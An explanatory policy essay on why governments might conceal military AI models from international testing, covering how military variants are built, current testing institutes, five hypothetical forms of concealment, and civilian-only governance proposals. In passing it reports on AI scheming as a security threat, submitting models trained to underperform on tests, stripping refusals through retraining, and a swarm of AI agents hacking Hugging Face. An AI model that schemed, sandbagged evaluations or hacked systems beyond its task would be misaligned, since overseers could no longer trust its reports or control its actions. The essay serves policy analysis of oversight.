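# Why states may hide military AI models from international testing, and what that does to testing agreements

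## Frontier models, their military use and how governments test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models for commercial customers, but armed forces and intelligence services want them too. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Under an international testing regime, states would also let each other, or a common body, evaluate their models or check evaluations already done. No binding regime of this kind for frontier models was publicly known by early December 2026, though calls for international oversight were growing. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI with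 advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

The model that a foreign tester would examine may be largely the same one that the host country's armed forces use. A state that opens its models to international testing may therefore also reveal something about its military capabilities, which gives it a motive to hide some of those models.

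### One set of weights, many uses

A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, drawn from a very large body of writing and computer code, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions the model predicts well, which for a computer program requires some understanding of what the program does. That understanding can help a programmer write a payroll system, an auditor find a mistake in it, or an intruder exploit the mistake. The training procedure does not separate civilian skills from military ones. Further training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

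Technology with both civilian and military applications is dual use, and the overlap is easiest to see in hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic was meanwhile sharing a version of Mythos with Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and other selected companies so that they could strengthen their own defences. When it proposed to add some 70 companies, for a total of about 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute (processing power) to serve the added companies without interfering with the government's own use, according to The Star's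 *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

The British government has also used frontier AI defensively. Two of its pilot projects used it to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Such a list shows the owner what to repair, but an adversary who obtained it could use it to find ways in.

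Military planning draws on more ordinary abilities. Staff officers read and reconcile many reports, compare courses of action and work out whether fuel will arrive in time. A model that can summarise contracts and find conflicts in a delivery schedule has much of what those tasks require, although that does not establish how well it would plan a campaign. Intelligence work also overlaps with civilian research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, runs a consortium with a group that will work with the US intelligence services' research agency on flawed reasoning, leaks of sensitive information and other weaknesses in language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the purpose is to support the use of language models for intelligence analysis. The same research would benefit a company that wants its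 model to read sources accurately.

### How a commercial model becomes a military variant

A military variant is a version of a model adapted for armed forces or intelligence services. An armed service can produce one by making some or all of four changes.

The first is to remove refusals. Commercial models decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or an intrusion, partly because of their training and partly because separate filters screen inputs and outputs. A developer can switch off the filters and train the model further on examples in which it complies. Neither step removes the model's knowledge. Developers frequently give government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because refusals would hide the abilities that the evaluators want to measure. Models with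 few refusals therefore already exist outside military programmes.

To remove a model's refusals for military use, a government needs either the developer's cooperation or the model's weights, and the developer may not cooperate. Anthropic would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

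A defence ministry that wants a model to know its equipment, doctrine and intelligence reporting could continue training it on secret documents. The procedure is the same as in earlier training but uses much less text, and it changes the weights somewhat. The new weights are sensitive because models can reproduce fragments of their training text under the right questioning. The ministry could instead leave the weights unchanged and let the model look up documents while it works, which keeps the secrets in the database. This choice matters for a testing regime because outsiders could evaluate the unchanged weights without access to classified material, but might be able to extract some of it from weights trained on secret documents.

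A model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs tools, which are software that turns its output into a database query, a map overlay or a command to another program. The Pentagon has many systems a model could connect to. Its AI office, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, supports a shared platform for military data and the Maven Smart System, which is used for military command and targeting. The office also intends to put more models on GenAI.mil, a hub that has given Pentagon staff access to generative AI since December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

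The last change is where the model runs. Around the start of May 2026, the Pentagon said it had reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, Insurance Journal reported. People without clearance cannot see a copy that runs there, the questions users ask it or the records of what it did. The agreements do not show whether any of the seven companies also removed a model's refusals or trained it on secret data, so the classified networks may run unaltered commercial models.

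Testing the commercial version of a model can reveal too much about the military version or too little, depending on how much the two differ. If the military version is the commercial model with different settings, a foreign tester can learn most of what it can do by testing the commercial one. But if the armed forces have added data, tools and more compute, the tester will miss whatever those additions contribute.

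### Who tests frontier models now

In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department, housed within NIST, tests frontier models. It was set up under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that these agreements gave it access to models before and after public release but were not legally binding. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so by Tom's Hardware's count every major US frontier developer was now taking part. Participation remained voluntary, and the center had no permanent basis in law.

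By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and an interagency group of national security experts, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback. NIST says the agreements also support testing in classified environments. CAISI is a civilian body, but security agencies also learn from its tests what the newest commercial models can do, so a foreign government that asked to see the results would be asking for something close to an intelligence assessment.

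The US government has since increasingly treated the work that way. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented an executive order on what Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls "nominally voluntary" reviews of new models. They also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements. Testing continued internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

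In August the White House decided against publishing its new framework for evaluating advanced models. Only the companies in the process would get the details, so allies outside it would not know them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

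The center is fragile. One director lasted four days in April, and his successor about three months. By October it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November it still had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*.

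That counterpart, the UK's AI Security Institute, dates from 2023 and tests leading models before release. It has more money than any similar government body, but it depends on companies voluntarily giving it access. The main companies are American or, like Google DeepMind in London, American-owned. Microsoft signed an agreement with it similar to the one with CAISI, according to Insurance Journal. The two institutes have also worked together directly. In April 2024 the UK and US governments agreed to develop safety tests jointly, and the US institute planned to involve the British one when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models, according to Jackson.

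The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and its AI talks with the United States take place in a separate dialogue. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

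The members mostly share knowledge of how to evaluate models. In San Diego they held technical workshops with researchers and companies to build consensus on evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute. They then published a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests, which NIST introduced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed a first best-practice guide for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks and model settings, score a model's output and draw out its best performance.

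Even in this friendly setting, evaluators do not share everything. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible but defends "selective disclosure", under which evaluators should withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards, and insights into how to break a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) cites the risks of misuse and of test questions leaking into future training data. The withheld subjects are also those that would most interest a defence ministry.

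No member of the network has a right to inspect another state's military models. The American and British institutes get access to models through agreements with the companies that make them, and the network's published work is about testing methods. That work doesn't require any state to hand over a model, civilian or military, or even to report that one exists.

### Five forms of concealment

Even if states accepted such a duty, a government could still hide a military capability in at least five ways. These are possibilities, and the examples are invented.

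A state could leave a model undeclared, which means never reporting its existence under the agreement. For example, it might report four frontier models to the common body and omit a fifth that a defence laboratory trained on its own computers, so the testers would not know to ask for it. In a milder version, the laboratory retrains a declared model on classified data and counts the result as the same model, so that it needs no new entry.

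A state could submit a weaker version of its model, such as an earlier copy or one trained to do badly at a particular task. A subtler method is to leave the weights unchanged but limit what the model can do in the test. A model's score depends on how much compute it may use on an answer, which tools it has and how hard the evaluator works to bring out its abilities, so the network's guide discusses these conditions at length. For example, a state might supply its best hacking model without the specialised tools that its military operators use. The model could then stall halfway through a simulated attack that the fielded system would finish, and the report would understate that system's abilities even though its figures were accurate.

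A third method is to claim an exemption, a clause that puts military or national security activity outside a rule's scope. Shortly before an evaluation, a government could transfer a model from a company to its defence ministry and tell the testers that the agreement no longer covers it. The government would not have lied, and everyone may know that the model exists, but the testers could not measure its capabilities. Outsiders also could not judge whether the transfer had a military purpose or was only meant to avoid the evaluation.

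The state could also let the tests go ahead and withhold results. It could evaluate a model itself, as the agreement allows, and send its partners the chapters on reliability and bias but not the one on cyberattacks. Governments do withhold findings from their own public. The halt to CAISI's reports is an example, though it broke no international commitment. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell why a state was withholding results, because a state with something to hide could give exactly the same reasonable grounds for discretion as the Canadian institute.

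Finally, a government could declare a model and submit it in full, but not disclose its military use. For example, foreign testers might accurately measure a logistics assistant run by a ministry of transport without learning that the army uses the same weights to plan strikes. This may be the easiest of the five for a state to do, because nothing in a general-purpose model shows who uses it or for what.

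As of early December 2026, there was no publicly documented case of a state doing any of these things to an international testing regime. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because there was no binding regime to deceive and successful concealment would leave no public trace.

The closest documented case involves two close allies, the United States and Britain. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Straight Arrow reported. On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, only to approved partners, and the British institute was not able to test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. His staff had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold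 new AI models*.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from Cairncross's office, and a senior US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Washington reversed the policy in October. Rozen reported the change in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, citing the Telegraph, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it in a speech the next day.

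This was not a case of hiding a military model, because the companies had announced the models, the reporting does not describe them as military variants, and Britain had no right to access them. But it shows that Britain's access was insecure, since a request from one White House office was enough to threaten it. Asked how durable the restored arrangement was, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

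## The case for keeping military models secret

The United States had a narrow reason for secrecy when it wanted to secure its own systems before Britain saw new American models. Defence and intelligence officials have a much broader case against letting foreigners examine a military model. They have not had to make it against a real proposal, so it rests on their general statements about military AI and on scholarship about secret weapons. The argument is that a test gives a rival information its spies would otherwise have to find, and the host cannot take that information back.

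### What a test could give away

The most obvious risk of international testing is that it shows other states what a military model can do. Suppose a foreign evaluator learns that a model completes a simulated network intrusion in seven of ten attempts. Its government then knows roughly what its defences must withstand and how its own models compare. Without that result, it has to guess and may start preparing too late. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a framework for deciding which new weapons to reveal, counts this delay in the adversary's response among the reasons for concealment.

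A model's failures may be more useful to a rival than its scores. Evaluators look for the conditions under which a model fails, and an enemy would want to know them too. If a test showed that a model for sorting reconnaissance images regularly misses vehicles under one kind of netting, the enemy would know which netting to use. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues for more outside evaluation of AI in diplomacy and security, but concedes that states have strategic reasons to conceal their models, tasks, data and evaluation standards.

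A model trained on secret documents can also leak them when queried, which could reveal capabilities, intentions and operational plans to an adversary, according to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025). It proposes an automated tool to estimate this risk during development. A defence ministry that worries about enemies querying its model has little reason to let a foreign evaluator query it for several days.

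A fair test also requires the host to share its elicitation techniques, which draw out the model's full performance. Without them, the score comes out too low. But a tester that learns these techniques can also use them on its own models.

The tester also has secrets, including the test method and hazardous test data of the kind that Canada's institute would withhold. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a host who knows the method can prepare for it. It compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the official emissions procedure in enough detail to write software that recognised it. In a test between rivals, the host would want to hide its model, and the tester would want to hide its data and method.

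Testing could also put a model's weights at risk. A tester who sends questions from abroad never holds the weights, but a thorough evaluator may want deeper access on the host's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) prefers on-site work because it gives full control over access to the weights, but acknowledges that governments may see it as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear espionage. That fear has some basis. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors in a data centre could gather details about the installed hardware, its weaknesses and the security systems around it. Someone trying to steal the weights would need much the same information.

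Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might work together. They judged joint evaluations harder than research on verification methods or shared protocols, though they do not advise against attempting them. Confidential testing, in which the evaluator learns only an agreed result, might remove much of the difficulty. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rivals might need several years before they could trust such a test if current AI hardware has flaws that nobody can repair.

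### Copying a model through its answers

Officials can also point to a current dispute in which, by their account, a rival gained a great deal without obtaining any model weights. The dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely use it on their own models. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on American models at industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

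The agencies say that since at least late 2024, these companies have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

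Some of the allegations bear directly on military secrecy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.AI had allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* explains that Anthropic had created Fable to give the public some of the capabilities of the restricted Mythos. If the accusation is right, a rival may have used a product on general sale to obtain some of the capabilities Anthropic was trying to restrict.

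China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The accusation came from security agencies on one side of the rivalry. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier, but they compete with the companies they accused. The practice is also not limited to Chinese companies, since Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, Engadget notes.

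A test would be a poor way to copy a whole model, because an evaluator would need far fewer than millions of requests to run it and the host could count them. But those requests might be enough to copy a narrow skill. An official who believes the advisory will therefore see even letting evaluators query a model as partly handing it over.

### Why hacking is the sharpest case

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an intruder do something the owner did not intend. Once the defender learns of the flaw and installs a patch, an attacker can no longer use it on that system, however much money or effort went into acquiring it.

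Most weapons, such as a new tank, still work after the enemy learns about them. But a "clandestine capability" may not work at all once an adversary knows of it, as the political scientists Green and Long (2017) observe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. Their example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers understood which weaknesses these techniques exploit, they could fix those weaknesses.

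How much a state loses by letting others test a model that finds vulnerabilities depends on what the testers see. If they see only how often the model succeeds against an invented network, they learn its general strength but nothing they could patch. If they watch it work, they learn which kinds of flaw it tends to find and can look for those first in their own systems. If they can run it freely, they can use it on their own networks and fix the flaws it finds, which would destroy most of its offensive value against them. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos for this defensive purpose, and intelligence services could no longer use the flaws those companies repaired against them.

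Even perfect secrecy would not preserve this advantage for long, because a rival with a comparable model can find the same flaws on its own. The Straits Times reports that observers see China as only slightly behind the United States. An official could conclude that secrecy matters most while one side is ahead. A critic could answer that such a short-lived secret justifies delaying a test by some months, but not refusing it forever.

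### When states show a secret capability

Governments reveal some military capabilities because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, summed up the official position in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." It is hard to know which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

Earlier scholars mostly held that states have few incentives to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, qualify that view for long peacetime competitions, when a reputation for strength can impress rivals and allies for years. They expect states to be more likely to reveal a capability if it is not unique, meaning that they could do the same job another way if they lost it, and if the adversary would struggle to counter it.

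The two men's earlier article describes a case at each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept the programme secret because it would have been extremely valuable in a war and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. Changing the communications would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist.

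Applied to AI, the theory implies that whether a state benefits from revealing a model depends on what the model does. One model might plan supply so well that an army can move a division in days instead of weeks. A rival could not remove this advantage by patching its software. It would have to build something comparable or station more troops near the border, and knowing about the model might persuade it not to start a war. The owner therefore has good reason to show what the model can do. Another model might be valuable because it has found a route into the rival's air defence network. The owner has to keep this model secret, because revealing it would prompt the rival to search the network, and the owner might have no second route.

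A state can also show that a weapon works while hiding how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about the technology, according to Green and Long. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that leaders can disclose just enough about a weapon to convince others of an ability while withholding the technical data. American officials already talk about military AI in roughly this way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the aim was to "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority", according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Officials gave few details of how the armed forces would use the systems, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

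None of this is an argument for foreign testing, because a government that sends a signal chooses what to reveal, when and to whom, while in a test the evaluator decides what to ask. Timing matters because disclosure can be most valuable in a crisis, for instance as a substitute for military action, one of the situations that CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies. A state that has already shown its model to inspectors has less left to reveal. On the other hand, Green and Long note that an adversary is likely to disbelieve a bare claim to possess a secret weapon. A credible outside test of the supply model might therefore be the best way for its owner to convince an adversary of what it can do.

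Their main evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Holmes complains that they hesitate to draw lasting lessons from it, so applying the theory to AI is still an inference. But the case supports the officials' fear of disclosure. After a spy ring told the Soviets that the Americans could track their missile submarines, the United States needed years to recover even part of that ability.

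### Hiding weakness

Secrecy also protects states whose models are worse than their rivals think. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. Soviet designers crowded missiles and guns onto the upper decks, where everyone could see them, while American designers stored missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable but were inferior. An inspection of their actual performance would have deprived Moscow of the political advantage of looking stronger, and a test of a mediocre military model could deprive a state of the same advantage.

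Even the best-equipped armed forces show signs of weakness. One US official told DefenseScoop that tasks that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil hub did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The interview appears in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), along with Michael's admission that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". A tester who found such a bottleneck would learn something useful about American readiness.

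A state can refuse testing to hide that its military model is weak. This works because states with strong models also have good reasons to refuse, especially where hacking is concerned, so outsiders can't tell from a refusal whether a model is strong or weak. If only states with weak models had reasons to refuse, refusing would reveal the weakness.

### How much armed forces already depend on these models

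The value of secrecy depends on whether frontier models matter to armed forces, and in the United States they now do. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), Anthropic partnered with the defence contractor Palantir in late 2024 to bring Claude to intelligence and defence users, and in July 2025 it announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Before the wider agreements of May 2026, Claude was the only AI tool permitted in classified settings, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), though TechSpot describes it as one of few. TechSpot also reported that the armed forces had used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. For a time, therefore, a foreigner who tested the commercial Claude was examining a model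 closely related to the main one on America's secret networks.

Oracle soon joined the seven companies in the May agreements, which cover secret and top-secret networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Newer suppliers said the military now cleared them for those networks in under three months, down from 18 or more (Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*). By then more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the GenAI.mil hub. On 31 August, after months of security testing, the hub added a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

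OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out unusually detailed terms for the company's classified work with the Pentagon. OpenAI promises to run its models only in the cloud, keep control of their safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. It says it does not supply models with "guardrails off". The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", within limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check how the contract is carried out. If the account is accurate, the model itself may hold few secrets that the commercial version lacks, and the department most needs to protect information about how it uses the model.

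Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how strongly officials feel about controlling how they use AI models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth compared the company's limits to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", Financial Express reported. In August 2026 a California court struck down one of two supply chain risk designations against Anthropic as unconstitutional retaliation for its public statements. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had argued that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this concern reasonable. They cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope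 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic later resolved those refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government use, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials said the two-to-one ruling itself threatened security, partly because it could cut the government off from Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

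The court thus accepted that even a domestic supplier's influence over a military model can be a security risk. Officials who share that view are unlikely to welcome a foreign evaluator. The refusals also show how a test could reveal a weakness, since an enemy who knew which requests the model refused would know when its users had to work without it.

Much less is public about China. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from an American think tank, reports that as Chinese language models have improved, the People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate them across its command and intelligence systems. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield. Three months earlier China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting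 that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. They show that China considers AI militarily important, which gives it the same motives for concealment, but they do not show what its armed forces have put into service.

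### What secrecy costs the state that keeps it

The secrecy that hides weapons from foreigners also hides them from much of the state's own government. The United States protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, which only a short list of people may know about. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players learn nothing about these weapons except that they exist and will work. One wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody can practise with under realistic conditions may fail when it is needed.

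An AI model's hidden fault may be in its behaviour. It may covertly pursue aims its operators did not give it, which researchers call scheming. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) treats scheming as a possible national security threat and urges defence and intelligence agencies to look for it in their existing test programmes. A US official could accept that advice and still reject foreign testers, since Americans with security clearances can test American models. Washington has already endorsed this principle in its 2023 declaration on military AI, which calls for systems that a state's own defence personnel can understand and audit, as Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) recounts.

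Internal testing may not be good enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says armed forces have fielded undertested AI before, citing Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known kinds of failure. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy holds that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. A programme office under that pressure has little incentive to report bad news, and secrecy leaves fewer other people who could. When a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident became public. A similar incident inside a classified network might never become known outside the programme.

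The other danger of secrecy is that rivals may overestimate the hidden models. A government that cannot measure its opponent's models has to plan against an estimate, and cautious planners estimate high. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could one day let a nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. A state that believed its opponent was close to such a lead might rush its own models into service, or even consider striking first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in predictions of this kind, but hype can also be dangerous if a frightened government believes it and has no test results to correct it.

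Disclosing a military model would not necessarily reassure anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that officials may misread what they are shown if they lack the background to assess it. Secrecy may also protect a model less than the state that owns it thinks. Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation uncovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone detected it. *Don't bet the future* uses the case to argue that a state cannot be sure what its rivals already know. A rival's spies could therefore already know about a model that is hidden from inspectors and from most of the owner's own analysts.

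Defenders of secrecy can reply that governments should deal with dangerous misunderstandings by talking to each other, without opening any models. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But the two countries have a poor record of communicating in crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

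## The case for agreements that leave military models out

A government that refuses to show anyone its military models can still make agreements about AI. It could accept tests of civilian models only, or skip testing and promise to warn other governments when one of its systems fails dangerously. Supporters of both approaches want states to agree now on what they can accept, because negotiations that include armed forces may take many years or fail. Civilian-only testing is so far only a proposal by scholars, but the United States and China have agreed to set up a warning system.

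### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards. It would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that they had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Each country's own regulator would deal with the companies.

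Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. National regulators enforce the agency's standards. If a country's oversight falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, and China and the European Union have related policies. A country whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

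In the AI version, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. The strictest form of the plan would make these bans a condition of certification. International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a violator is a burden that each state hopes another will take on. If the bans were already in national law, they would apply automatically unless a state acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this form would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if a few key markets left.

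Testing would take place under national licences. A developer might need a licence to train any model with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. Before training began, the developer would tell its regulator about the data, the training procedure and the hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that training ran on the declared hardware. The compute threshold would have to change over time, since better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute.

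This design addresses part of the officials' fear of exposure, because foreign inspectors would never need to handle a model. The plan warns that states with weaker AI industries may try to learn secrets through an international body, as some scholars believe happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

But other countries would then have to rely on the national regulator. The current American arrangement would probably not qualify, because companies take part in it voluntarily.

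### Why the plan starts with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They start with civilian AI partly because companies lead the field. In 2022, US companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested roughly $3 billion. Nuclear weapons and the internet, by contrast, began in state programmes. This reason still holds in 2026, because the Pentagon gets its most capable models from commercial developers.

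Civilian rules also looked achievable. The leading AI states were already debating their own laws, and aviation, shipping and finance offered working examples of international standards. Arms control, by contrast, is slow and often fails. The authors say governments should pursue it in parallel, but they do not want its difficulties to delay civilian regulation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that agreement among a few major players could be enough to start.

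The case for leaving military models out doesn't assume that military AI is safe. Trager and colleagues warn that competition between armed forces can be much harsher than competition between companies, and that states behind in the race may have the strongest reasons to cut corners. They expect civilian rules to help indirectly. Most military technology relies on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer commercial models could lead to safer military ones. Regulators could also test monitoring methods on companies before anyone proposes them for armed forces.

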